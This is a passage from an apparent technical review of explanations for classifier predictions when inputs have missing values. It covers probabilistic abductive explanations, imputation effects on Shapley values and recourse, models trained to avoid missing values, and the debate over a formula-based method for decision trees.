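When values are missing, some of the known values can meet the threshold even if all of them together do not. If x₁ is unknown and x₂ = 1 in the first example, the probability of a yes is only 0.5. The empty set would still explain a yes at a threshold of 0.7, because it ignores x₂. Béjar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the known values guarantee the target set. Anyone who uses their formula without this assumption should first check that all the known values together meet the threshold.

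An empty explanation may also mean the threshold is too low to be informative. If a classifier labels 96% of patients healthy, then at a threshold of 0.95 the empty set explains every healthy result, and those patients learn nothing about their own cases.

### How hard the search is

The search is hard because there are exponentially many sets of features to choose from, and checking even one of them can mean counting exponentially many completions. Bassan and colleagues report that Wäldchen and colleagues proved the problem NP^PP-hard in 2021 for a general class of logical formulas, and that this result extends to neural networks and tree ensembles. NP corresponds to choosing the set, and PP to counting the completions.

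Counting completions is easy for decision trees, but choosing which features to include in the explanation is still hard. Arenas and others proved in 2022 that finding a probabilistic explanation that contains no smaller valid explanation is NP-hard for decision trees, even with uniform inputs, whereas finding an exact one takes polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues showed that for neural networks and tree ensembles, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest size, unless P = NP.

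According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), linear models are the main exception so far. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows that a slightly relaxed version of the problem can be solved efficiently for these models, though only for yes/no features.

The search also becomes easier if the explanation covers the whole classifier instead of one input. Bassan and colleagues measure how often two random inputs that agree on the chosen features get the same class. In the example with x₁ and x₂, this probability is 0.625 when no feature is fixed and 0.75 when x₂ is. Fixing x₂ makes the prediction for (1, 1) less certain, but it makes predictions more certain on average. They prove that fixing more features never lowers this average, so deletion works again. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, deletion finds a minimal set in polynomial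 time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. But such a set shows which features matter across all applicants, and does not explain why the bank refused a particular applicant's loan.

To explain a single prediction by a large model, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, estimate the probabilities by sampling. They fill in the free features at random, run the classifier, and record how often the class stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true probability, with a chance of error of at most α, if the number of samples is at least

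ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, 738 samples are enough, however large the model is. Testing 20 features with the same overall chance of error takes about 1,340 samples per test. Reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies these numbers by 25. An alternative, approximate model counting, uses a logic solver to estimate how many completions get the class. It is slower than sampling but bounds the error as a proportion of the true number.

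### How much shorter the explanations are

Izza and colleagues tested the sampling method on random forests for 17 public datasets, with a threshold of 0.95. Exact explanations averaged 8.4 features across the datasets and probabilistic ones 4.0. For six of the datasets, the average results were:

| Dataset | Features in the data | Exact explanation | Probabilistic explanation | Probability reached |
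|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signals (ionosphere) | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Soybean diseases | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 |
| German credit | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Parity | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 |
| Income (Adult) | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.97 |

In the artificial parity dataset, the class depends on whether a count is odd or even. Freeing any relevant feature makes both classes equally likely, so lowering the threshold helps little. On each of the 17 datasets, explanations took less than 7 seconds on average.

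They also tested approximate counting on small neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. With a threshold of 0.99, the probabilistic explanations had between 9 and 13 pixels, compared with between 19 and 30 for the exact ones. Here the probabilistic explanations took far longer to compute, between 28 and 345 seconds on average depending on the pair of digits, compared with about half a second for an exact one. For 0 and 8, the program ran out of time on 11 of 100 images.

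For single decision trees, the gains were often smaller. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 shortened the average explanation from 7.5 to 2.4 features on a dataset of spam emails, but only from 8.2 to 7.8 on the letters dataset. Despite the weakness of the one-pass procedure, at least 96% of its explanations on every dataset contained no smaller qualifying set. The procedure took about 0.01 seconds or less. Finding the smallest possible explanation took up to 18 seconds on average, and the result was rarely much shorter. On the income dataset, for example, the smallest explanations averaged 5.6 features and the one-pass explanations 5.8.

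All these probabilities are shares of the feature space under a uniform distribution. A rule that holds for 97% of all combinations of values might hold for a larger or smaller share of actual credit applicants, which these experiments do not measure.

Wang and colleagues used a distribution learned from data. They explained boosted trees on a version of the income dataset with only 11 features, which let them find the shortest exact explanations by trying every set of features. These had 4.3 features on average. Explanations with two features already had an average same-decision probability of 0.95, and those with three had 0.98, though some explanations fell below these averages. Anchors did at least as well on this dataset, with 0.98 for about two features.

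On images of the digits 3 and 5, however, Anchors reached a probability of only 0.66 against a target of 0.95. Explanations from Wang and colleagues reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten pixels. The researchers tested 50 images and estimated each probability from 10,000 samples drawn from their own learned distribution. Anchors had relied on local changes to each image, so the comparison favours their method if the learned distribution is inaccurate.

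### Rare errors against long explanations

The main objection to a threshold below 1 is that it allows explanations that are wrong for some inputs. Like heuristic explanations, they can give the same reasons for an approved loan and a declined one. For example, a project mark of 8 explains a B at a threshold of 0.99, but a student with the same project mark and full marks in everything else gets an A. Unlike heuristic methods, this method can compute or bound how often this happens.

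A low rate of exceptions does not show who the exceptions are. Every exception to the project rule is a student with a weighted sum of at least 9, which requires an exam score above 8.3. A lender's rule that holds for 98% of applicants could likewise be wrong for every member of a small group.

Unlike an exact explanation, a probabilistic one can fail when a missing value becomes known. If the student with (5, 10, 5, u) hears that she has a B with probability 0.9 and then gets 9.5 for her project, her grade is an A and the explanation for a B no longer applies.

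The usual reply is that people cannot use exact explanations that are too long. Izza and colleagues cite the limits of human cognition, and their credit example supports this. A rejected applicant can do little with a list of 12 conditions but may be able to follow three. An auditor who has to prove that a lender never uses a certain feature needs an exact explanation, even a long one, because a single exception matters and a program can check the list.

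The reply is much weaker when the exact explanation is already short. On the income data that Wang and colleagues used, accepting an average error rate of 5% shortens the explanation by only about two features. Their experiments and those of Izza and colleagues measure how long explanations are and how often they hold, but not whether people understand the shorter ones better or notice that they have exceptions.

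## Filling in missing values before explaining

The usual way to handle missing values is to impute them, then predict and explain as if the input were complete. This is simpler than checking every completion or weighting completions by probability.

Filling in the missing values first always produces a single prediction, even when there are only two classes and the known values don't guarantee either one. It works with any classifier and any explanation tool, and usually adds little computing time.

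Single imputation fills each gap once, for example with the feature's average or with values from the most similar past records. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times, and the spread of the values shows how uncertain the estimate is. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), a popular method, predicts each incomplete feature from the others and repeats this in rounds. Researchers also use MICE to produce a single estimate per gap.

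### A correct grade with an invented reason

The student whose exam script is lost has the marks (5, u, 5, 8). Suppose the school gives her a 5 for the exam, the average of her quiz and homework marks. The input becomes (5, 5, 5, 8) and the grade is B, which is correct because she gets a B whatever her exam mark is.

If the deletion procedure tests the features in the order Q, X, H, R, it drops the quiz mark first and returns {X, R}. The student is told that she got a B because she had 5 in the exam and 8 in the project. The rule is true, but the 5 was filled in, not given by an examiner. If her exam script is found and its mark is 9.5, {X, R} no longer guarantees a B.

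Testing the imputed features first prevents this. The procedure then drops all of them whenever the known values guarantee the grade, so the explanation contains only known marks. Here it returns {Q, R}.

The change does not help when the grade depends on the missing mark. For (5, u, 5, 0), an imputed exam mark of 6 gives a score of 5.6 and a C. The only abductive explanation is {Q, X, R}, because other exam marks would give a B, a D or an E. The school can truthfully say only that she would get a C if her exam mark were 6.

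*The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* (Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai, 2019) describes the same problem in a hospital. A model predicts how long a patient will stay, and LIME lists the factors behind the prediction. The third most important is an albumin level of 2.4, but nobody has tested the patient's albumin. A doctor who looks for the result in the patient's record will not find it and may stop trusting the system.

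Troponin is a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. If the explanation for a low-risk prediction includes a low troponin level that was imputed, a doctor who does not check where the value came from may assume that a test has ruled out a heart attack.

### Three ways to repair the explanation

The simplest fix is to mark the imputed values. Ahmad and colleagues do this with an extra column in the explanation, and they also recommend a disclaimer. They warn that users may still rely too much on the system's output.

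Some clinicians want imputed values to be labelled. In *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at French trauma centres about models that predict severe bleeding. Respondents were shown a patient with no haemoglobin value and offered the average as a substitute. Almost all of the 23 people who answered this part said that the average did not influence their decision. One asked that imputation be "clearly indicated, ideally with the associated uncertainty". The sample is small. Of the 214 people invited, 55 responded and only 20 answered every question.

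Labelling a value as an estimate doesn't show how the explanation would change if the value were different. Imputing several times and comparing the explanations can show this. If the exam marks imputed for the student with (5, u, 5, 8) are 4, 7 and 9, {Q, R} is an explanation for all three, but {X, R} is one only for 4 and 7. But agreement between a few imputations proves little. For (5, 10, 5, u), with all project marks equally likely, there is about a 35% chance that ten random imputations all give a B, although an A is possible.

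It is also possible to explain the imputation method and the classifier together, as one function of the known values. Suppose the school always replaces a missing exam mark with the average of the quiz and homework marks. The weighted sum is then

0.3Q + 0.6 × (Q + H)/2 + 0.1H = 0.6Q + 0.4H.

For the student with (5, u, 5, 8), the combined function has two explanations, {Q, R} and {H, R}. Both contain only marks she received, but {H, R} guarantees a B only if the school estimates the exam mark this way. With real exam marks, a student with 5 in the homework and 8 in the project can get an A.

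The combined function can also be hard to understand. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an estimate based on similar records is easy to explain by showing those records. Estimates from methods such as MICE, which use some imputed values to predict others, are harder to explain.

### Effects on feature attributions

Most research on this problem concerns Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. If v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S, the Shapley value of feature i is

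φᵢ = the sum of |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all sets S without i.

This is the average change in the output when feature i joins the others, over all orders in which the m features can join.

For a linear model, the usual attribution formula simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature filled in with its average therefore gets an attribution of zero, as Vo and colleagues show for a regression with one feature. In the weighted sum of marks without the project, suppose the average exam mark is 6. Imputing 6 for a missing exam mark makes the exam look irrelevant. Imputing 5 gives the exam an attribution of −0.6, so a mark the student never received counts against her. If her real mark was 9, the correct attribution is +1.8.

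Vo and colleagues also tested six imputation methods on four datasets, deleting between 20% and 80% of the values at random. They compared the resulting Shapley values with those of a model trained on the original data. For Californian house prices with 20% of the values missing, the mean squared errors were:

| Method | Error of the predictions | Error of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| missForest (random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 |
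| XGBoost without imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 |
| DIMV (conditional averages) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| MICE | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Average | 0.254 | 0.175 |
| GAIN (neural networks) | 0.317 | 0.217 |

Filling gaps with the average gave predictions almost as accurate as those with MICE, but more than doubled the error of the Shapley values. The best method for predictions was not always the best for explanations. On images of handwritten digits, however, missForest restored the missing pixels most accurately and preserved the Shapley values best.

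XGBoost, a program for boosted trees that accepts missing values, had by far the largest error in the table. Part of this error probably comes from comparing different types of model. The reference model for the house prices was a linear regression, and two types of model can have different Shapley values even on complete data.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) found a similar gap between accuracy and explanation. The study deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines and trained boosted trees to predict quality. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 when the missing values were filled in with MICE, and 0.48 when they were filled in with averages. But using averages greatly understated the importance of alcohol, the most important feature, because averages replace extreme values, which have the largest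 effects.

Their main concern is false precision. Under Rubin's rules, the standard way to combine k imputations, the pooled estimate is the average of the k results, and its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/k) × B,

where W is the average variance within each filled-in dataset and B is the variance between their results. Single imputation leaves out B, so its confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. In simulations with up to 40% of the values missing, nominal 95% intervals based on single imputation often contained the correct importance far less than 95% of the time. In most cases, only multiple imputation came close.

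*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers data from several sites, some of which lack whole groups of features. Imputing missing values before computing Shapley values produced mean squared errors up to 3.1 times as large as those of methods without imputation. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) suggest checking for harmful effects of imputation with explainable boosting machines, which are accurate models that users can inspect directly.

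Both Vo et al. and Golchian and Wright removed values before training, so imputation changed the model as well as the inputs. Their results therefore do not show how much an explanation changes when the classifier is fixed and only one person's input has missing values.

### Advice that fails for the real person

Imputation can do more harm when the explanation recommends an action. A counterfactual explanation, also known as algorithmic recourse, describes a small change to the input that would lead to a better outcome. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) listed missing values as an open problem for this kind of explanation.

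Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values*, give the example of a loan applicant who earns $30,000, has two existing loans and does not state an income. The lender fills in the average income, $66,000. The classifier rejects the application with either income, but paying off one loan would be enough for approval only with the imputed income. If the lender then approves the loan based on that income, the applicant may be unable to repay it.

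For linear classifiers with one feature filled in with its average, Kanamori and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far, on average, the recommended change is from the best one. The bound increases with the feature's weight and variance, and with the probability that imputation changes the prediction.

Their own method, ARMIN, uses multiple imputation. It looks for the change a with the lowest cost c(a) that works for a large enough share of completions:

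minimise c(a) subject to Pr(κ(v + a) = desired class | z) ≥ ρ.

In their experiments, ARMIN draws 100 completions with MICE and requires the change to work for at least 75 of them. With ρ = 1, the change would have to work for every completion in the sample. The following recommendations are for a borrower whose monthly income is missing:

| Method | Recommended change | Cost | Works with the real income? |
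|---|---|---|---|
| Income known | 3 fewer seriously late payments | 3.00 | yes |
| Average income | use 0.49 less of the credit limit | 2.75 | no |
| Every sampled completion | 3 fewer late payments and 0.36 less credit use | 5.42 | yes |
| ARMIN | 3 fewer seriously late payments | 3.00 | yes |

Experiments on five datasets show the same pattern as this single example. Recommendations based on single imputation failed much more often than ARMIN's. Recommendations that had to work for every sampled completion were reliable but had a higher cost, in one case 3.59 times that of ARMIN's. On the credit data, raising ρ above 0.6 hardly improved reliability, and in individual cases the cost rose sharply once ρ passed about 0.9. ARMIN also took much longer to run than single imputation, at about 230 seconds per person compared with about half a second for a random forest on one credit dataset.

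In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) compared ARMIN with nine methods designed for complete inputs. Five of the nine are "robust" methods, which look for changes that still work if the model changes slightly. They used neural networks trained on four datasets and deleted one to three values per input at random. With one value missing, the median share of recommendations that worked for the real input was 85.6% for robust methods and 71.3% for the others. With three missing, these shares fell to 70.3% and 58.9%.

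Nine of the ten methods always found a change that worked for the imputed input, so their failures came from the difference between the imputed and real values. The results were worst for a power plant described by only four sensor readings, where two missing values are half of the input. ARMIN's recommendations worked for 75% of these inputs, more than any other method achieved with MICE, but they often described very unusual operating conditions, which an engineer may not be able to produce.

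Leofante and colleagues also note that the current class of an incomplete input may be unknown, which makes it unclear what a "different" prediction would be. They therefore let the user choose the desired class.

Another option is to ask for the missing values that matter most for the recommendation. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) describes a method for choosing the next feature to obtain by how much it would add to the explanation per unit of cost. The method also offers statistical guarantees for recommendations based on partial information, so an applicant can decide whether to act now or provide more data. On seven datasets, it needed substantially fewer features than existing acquisition methods, with comparable accuracy.

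### Treating "missing" as a value

A model can avoid imputation by accepting "missing" as an input. During training, XGBoost learns a default branch for each split in a tree, which it follows when the value is missing. Other tree models treat "missing" as a separate category, and some models add a yes/no feature for each original feature to record whether its value is present.

The classifier then assigns one class to every partially specified input, and the definition of an abductive explanation applies with u as one more value in each domain. Suppose the school counts a missing exam as 0. The student with (5, u, 5, 0) has a score of 2 and gets an E. The explanation must include all four features, including "the exam mark is missing". Unlike an imputed mark, this is a fact about her record. It also suggests a next step, finding the script. But the classifier now gives her a definite E, although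 her real exam mark could have earned her a B.

Ahmad and colleagues favour recording whether a test took place because explanations then refer to something that happened. In their data on hospital stays, a model using these records had an average error of 2.46 days, compared with 2.08 days for MICE and 4.09 days for a model using only features with no missing values.

However, an explanation may give a missing value more importance than it deserves. In the house price data with 40% of the values missing, Vo and colleagues found that missing incomes had Shapley values of up to about +1.6 in XGBoost, while missing coordinates had Shapley values as low as about −1.2. They had deleted the data at random, so whether a value was missing gave no information about the price. The attributions may correctly describe how the model uses missing values, but a user could easily mistake them for facts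 about houses.

Default branches do not make recommendations reliable either. When Kanamori and colleagues removed more values from inputs to XGBoost, fewer of the recommended changes worked for the original inputs. In one credit example, the best change for the complete input was to raise an external risk score by 20 points. With one feature missing, the method instead recommended four changes, including lowering that score by 6 points. Together, these four changes did not alter the decision for the complete input.

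### Training models to need missing values less often

The other way to avoid imputation is to train a model that rarely needs the missing values. In *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, Stempfle and colleagues measure how often a model h relies on them. For an input x, ρ(h, x) is 1 if computing the prediction requires at least one missing value, and 0 otherwise. The average over all inputs is ρ(h), and training minimises

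expected prediction error + α × ρ(h).

A larger α puts more weight on avoiding missing values. In a decision tree, the penalty discourages testing a feature that is missing for many of the cases at that point. In a linear model, feature j adds (λ + α × m̄ⱼ) × |θⱼ| to the quantity that training minimises, where θⱼ is the feature's weight, m̄ⱼ is the share of cases in which it is missing, and λ is the ordinary penalty that keeps the model small. Features that are often missing therefore tend to drop out of the model.

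The method works well for trees because they can use a feature only for the people who are likely to have it. In the example of cognitive impairment, the ordinary tree starts with the MRI scan that most patients lack. The new tree starts with a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores. It never needs a missing value, and its accuracy is almost the same, with an AUROC of 0.73 instead of 0.74. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

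For random forests, the results on four datasets were:

| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with penalty | Relies on missing values, ordinary | Relies on missing values, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 75.0% | 78.0% | 66.1% | 3.2% |
| Credit risk | 77.3% | 76.3% | 65.4% | 5.8% |
| Life expectancy | 97.8% | 97.2% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| High blood pressure | 81.6% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 0.2% |

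The improvement was much smaller for single decision trees, which needed missing values in at most 18.3% of cases even without the penalty. For linear models, the penalty reduced reliance on missing values by 66 percentage points on average, but on the credit data the AUROC fell from 79.1% to 75.8%. Stempfle and colleagues always chose the model that relied least on missing values among those with at least 95% of the best AUROC, so they accepted some loss of accuracy from the start.

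When a tree reaches a leaf without testing a missing feature, the known values on the path guarantee the prediction, so an explanation can use them alone. Known values can also guarantee the prediction when the model does use a missing feature. A tree may test a missing feature whose branches all lead to the same class, and a linear model counts as relying on any missing feature with a non-zero weight, even one that could not change the class. The measure ρ therefore overstates how often missing values affect the prediction.

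The method needs usable patterns in the missing data. For example, if doctors always give the cognitive test to people over 65, a tree can check age first and use the test only for people over 65. Stempfle and colleagues prove that without such patterns, when each feature is missing independently at random, ρ(h) is at least the share of cases in which the model uses a feature times the share in which that feature is missing. If a model uses a feature in half of all cases and 40% of that feature's values are missing, the model relies on missing values in at least 20% of cases.

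The patterns also have to stay the same after training. If the clinic stops testing everyone over 65, the tree will start to need values that it does not have. The method also trains a new model, so it cannot explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made.

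## How often do missing values change the prediction?

Requiring an explanation to hold for every completion has few drawbacks if the completions nearly always get the same class. If they often get different classes, many users will receive a set of possible classes instead of one prediction, or no explanation at all when there are only two classes.

A missing value can affect a prediction in three senses. The model relies on the value if its usual way of computing the prediction needs it. The value can change the prediction if two completions of the input get different classes, and it does change the prediction if the class with the imputed value differs from the class with the true one. Reliance is the most common of the three and actual change the rarest. For the student with marks (7, u, u, 8), the score relies on both missing marks and an A is possible, but if the missing marks are uniformly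 distributed, the chance of an A is only 1 in 1,200, so almost any imputation would give her the right grade.

### A formula that answers whenever the completions agree

McTavish and colleagues measured how often missing values can change the prediction of a decision tree with two classes. Their method turns the tree into two logical formulas, one for "yes" and one for "no". Each leaf corresponds to the combination of conditions on the path to it. The "yes" formula joins the combinations for all the "yes" leaves with "or", and the "no" formula does the same for the "no" leaves. The Quine–McCluskey method then simplifies each formula. It finds all the minimal combinations of conditions that guarantee the class, then selects the fewest that together cover every input in the class.

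To classify an input with missing values, the program looks for a combination that the known values satisfy. If it finds none in either formula, it substitutes the known values into the "yes" formula and simplifies again. This extra step matters because the selection may have left out a combination that would settle the case. Suppose the "yes" formula is

(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃),

and x₁ is missing while x₂ and x₃ are both true. The known values satisfy neither combination, but substituting them leaves "x₁ or not x₁", which is always true, so the prediction is yes. The program can avoid the extra step by keeping the full list of minimal combinations, known as the Blake canonical form. In this example the list also contains "x₂ and x₃". For yes/no features, it consists of all the abductive explanations of all possible inputs.

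The program returns a prediction exactly when every completion of the missing values gets the same class. If the known values do not make the "yes" formula true, some completion makes it false, and the tree predicts no for that completion. Likewise, if the known values do not make the "no" formula true, the tree predicts yes for some completion. The program therefore fails to answer only when both classes are possible.

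If the formula returns a prediction, no imputation method can change it, because the true input and the imputed input are both completions and so get the same class. This holds regardless of why values are missing, even if people with high incomes are the ones who refuse to state them. Ordinary imputation can be biased in that situation, because the known features may not indicate why the value is missing.

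The corollary concerns the tree's prediction, not the real outcome. If a patient's failure to answer a question is itself evidence of a brain injury, a tree trained on complete records cannot use that evidence, even when the known values guarantee its prediction. The process that determines which values are missing also affects how many inputs get a guaranteed prediction, because losing a feature that the tree tests for every patient leaves more predictions uncertain than losing one that it tests for only a few.

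### Trees with half their values missing

For the experiment, McTavish and colleagues trained trees with at most three tests on any path. They used complete data for training, then removed values at random from the test cases. As a baseline, they followed each case's path through the tree and gave up at the first missing value. With each value missing half the time, the formula classified between 2.4 and 3.9 times as many cases as the baseline on the four main datasets:

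| Dataset | Cases | Class to predict | Cases decided, relative to baseline | Implied minimum share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | arrest within two years of release from prison | 2.4 times | 30% |
| Wine Quality | 6,497 | quality rating above 5 | 3.9 times | 48% |
| Wisconsin | 569 | malignant breast tumour | 2.6 times | 32% |
| Coupon | 12,684 | would accept a coupon | 3.4 times | 42% |

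The minimums in the last column follow from the experiment's design. All the values on a path with three tests are known with probability 0.5³ = 1/8, and this probability is higher for shorter paths, so the baseline classifies at least about 12.5% of the cases. Multiplying this by the ratio gives the minimum share that the formula classifies.

A cruder baseline classifies a case only if every feature in the tree is known. The formula classified between 16.1 and 64.6 times as many cases, depending on the dataset. A tree of this depth has at most seven tests, and all seven values are known in 1 case out of 128, so the baseline classifies at least about that share of cases. On the dataset with the ratio of 64.6, the formula therefore classified about half of the cases or more.

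McTavish and colleagues conclude that a tree's prediction is the same for most samples however one handles the missing data. This is clearly right when a moderate share of the values is missing. With 20% missing, all three tests on a path have known values in 51% of cases, before counting any cases the formula adds. The conclusion is doubtful for COMPAS with half the values missing. The standard learning program they used keeps splitting until it reaches the depth limit or a group contains a single class, so most paths probably have the full three tests, and the true share is then close to 30%. A method that requires certainty would give no prediction or explanation for the other 70%.

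Some of the improvement over the baseline may also come simply from ignoring pointless tests. The same learning program can end a path with a test whose two branches predict the same class, because the split still separates the cases into purer groups. The baseline makes no prediction if the value for that test is missing. If every path ended this way, ignoring the last test would by itself double the share of cases decided, from 1/8 to 1/4. But this cannot explain all of the improvement, because McTavish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GOSDT, a program that finds optimal trees and penalizes every leaf, which rules out pointless tests, and the formula still classified substantially more cases than either baseline.

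Results on nine further datasets were similar, apart from one where the tree usually had only a single test.

### Picking a tree to suit the missing values

Many different trees often perform almost equally well. McTavish and colleagues used a program called TreeFARMS to find every tree of the same maximum depth whose training score was within 0.02 of the best, where the score is the error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf. For COMPAS, they found about 12,800 such trees on average. Removing those with pointless final tests left about 3,900, which computed only about 2,100 different functions.

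A case now counted as decided if at least one tree in the set guaranteed its class. Most cases were decided even when more than half of the values were missing. Using the best available tree for each case was about as accurate as the optimal tree would have been with complete data.

High coverage is less surprising when there are many trees to choose from, since they can use different features. With half the values missing, three trees that each test a single, different feature would together decide 87.5% of cases. The accuracy result is more useful because it suggests that switching to another tree reduces accuracy only slightly.

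If a lender switches trees, two applicants with identical true values could get different decisions because different values were missing from their forms. Two near-optimal trees could also guarantee opposite classes for the same applicant, and the decision would then depend on the rule for choosing between them. Switching also does not help explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made, because the guarantee applies to the substitute tree.

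### A dispute about the formula

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that the formula is an unnecessary and sometimes impossibly slow way to answer these questions. For the trees they built from r pairs of features, the number of minimal combinations for "yes" roughly doubles with every added pair:

| Pairs | Nodes in the tree | Minimal combinations for "yes" | Time to list combinations for both classes | Time for the full simplification |
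|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 22 | 0.01 s | 0.13 s |
| 5 | 33 | 94 | 0.84 s | 40 s |
| 6 | 39 | 190 | 11 s | 46 min |
| 7 | 45 | 382 | 161 s | stopped after more than 41 h |
| 9 | 57 | 1,534 | 18 h | not attempted |

Working directly on the tree avoids the list, so checking whether given values guarantee a class takes a fraction of a second, even for trees with thousands of nodes. The program took 1.71 seconds to find an abductive explanation for a tree with 1,203 nodes and just under four minutes for one with 6,003.

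They designed these trees to be difficult, but ordinary data can be difficult too. When McTavish and colleagues allowed paths of four or five tests, the conversion did not finish within 12 hours on COMPAS or Wine Quality. For those two datasets, they skipped the simplification whenever a formula had more than eight variables, so their results there are lower bounds.

The other objection concerns the use of formulas to recognise trees that compute the same function. A function can have several smallest formulas. For example, "the three values are not all equal" can be written as

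(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₃) or (x₃ and not x₁),

or with every "not" moved to the other feature in its pair. Both versions are as short as possible. If a program returned one version for the first tree and the other version for the second, comparing them would wrongly suggest that the trees differ.

McTavish and colleagues prevent this by sorting the input to the selection stage and requiring that stage to be deterministic, so that it always returns the same result for the same input. Under these conditions, their proof is correct. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that nobody has formally verified that the software behaves this way, although McTavish and colleagues told them they had inspected and tested its code. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev do not report a case in which the software failed to do so.

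They also show that the requirement is avoidable. The full list of minimal combinations is unique, so comparing two full lists would be enough. A faster method is to check each path in one tree against the paths in the other that lead to a different class. If some input could follow both paths in any such pair, the trees differ; otherwise they are equivalent. Comparing two trees of 1,203 nodes this way took 3.7 seconds.

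Marques-Silva and Ignatiev have the stronger argument about computation, but the measured rates for missing values still hold. Whether all completions get the same class depends only on the function the tree computes, so a faster correct algorithm would give the same answer in every case. If the selection stage did behave inconsistently, the program would overstate the number of different functions among the near-optimal trees, but it would not wrongly report that a prediction is guaranteed.

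### Deeper trees and gaps that occur naturally

Those rates come from very small trees. The share of cases in which every value on the path is known falls quickly as paths get longer:

| Tests on the path | 10% of values missing | 20% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that each test uses a different value and that values go missing independently. Checking all the completions decides more cases than this, and McTavish and colleagues report similar conclusions for paths of up to five tests. But trees in use can have longer paths. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mention a published 161-node tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, and a binary tree of that size must have some paths with at least seven tests.

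The artificial gaps are also less realistic than they could be. Before training, McTavish and colleagues replaced each numerical feature with yes/no features such as "age below 5" and "age below 8", and in the main experiment they removed these independently. A case could therefore be missing the answer to "age below 5" but not to "age below 8". When they removed whole features instead, which is closer to what happens when nobody records a person's age, the trees decided somewhat fewer cases.

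The researchers deleted the incomplete records from COMPAS, Coupon and FICO. In FICO, a credit dataset with 10,459 applicants, this left only 2,502. They could have used the other three quarters to measure how often real missing values leave the prediction undetermined.

Stempfle and colleagues used real-world datasets with missing values, but they measured how often a model relies on a missing value, which gives only an upper limit on how often the class could change. For a random forest, that limit may be far above the true rate. Suppose 60 of 100 trees vote yes without needing a missing value, and the other 40 do need one. The forest relies on missing values, but those 40 trees cannot change the majority. A forest with a large majority for one class can keep its prediction despite many missing values, while a single missing value may change the prediction if the majority is narrow. Neither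 McTavish and colleagues nor Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested forests or neural networks.

In related work, medical statisticians have measured how much predictions vary when the same data are imputed repeatedly. *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome* (2018) found that the variation in individual patients' predictions depended strongly on how the analyst combined the imputations, and it recommends abandoning single imputation for this purpose. *Calibration of prediction rules for life-time outcomes* (2021) found that survival predictions varied widely with single imputation and much less with many imputations. For one method, predictions were still more stable with 1,000 imputations than with 100.

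These results show that a single imputation can make a patient's estimated risk look more certain than it is. They do not show how often the predicted class would change, because a risk can move from 60% to 70% without crossing a threshold. The repetitions also included refitting the models, so some of the variation comes from missing values in the training data. *Data as a Lever* (2025) found that the choice of imputation affected disagreement between models more when more values were missing, but there too the imputation changed the training data.

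### Obtaining another feature

When the completions get different classes, the most direct remedy is to find out one of the missing values. The most important feature in the model is not always the best one to ask for. Suppose a student has 5 in both the quiz and the homework, and the exam and project marks are missing (5, u, 5, u). The exam carries the most weight, but learning the exam mark can never settle the grade. The weighted sum cannot exceed 8, so whatever the exam mark, a project mark of 9 would bring an A and a project mark of 0 would not. Learning the project mark settles the grade if it is 7 or more, because the grade is then a B for a mark below 9 and an A for a mark of 9 or above.

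If all project marks are equally likely, asking for the project mark first settles the grade with a single request 30% of the time. Asking for the exam mark first always takes two requests, so it is better to start with the project mark, even if that mark is harder to obtain.

McTavish and colleagues show that obtaining features in the order a decision tree tests them is often wasteful, because a different order may guarantee the same prediction at a lower cost. To find a better order, they used Q-learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error. Each attempt takes a random training record and starts with every feature unknown. The program chooses features that the tree uses, one at a time, and for each it incurs the cost and learns the value from the record. The attempt ends with a reward once the known values satisfy one of the combinations in the Blake canonical form, which means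 they contain an abductive explanation. After 10,000 attempts, the program can recommend which feature to obtain next in the situations it has encountered.

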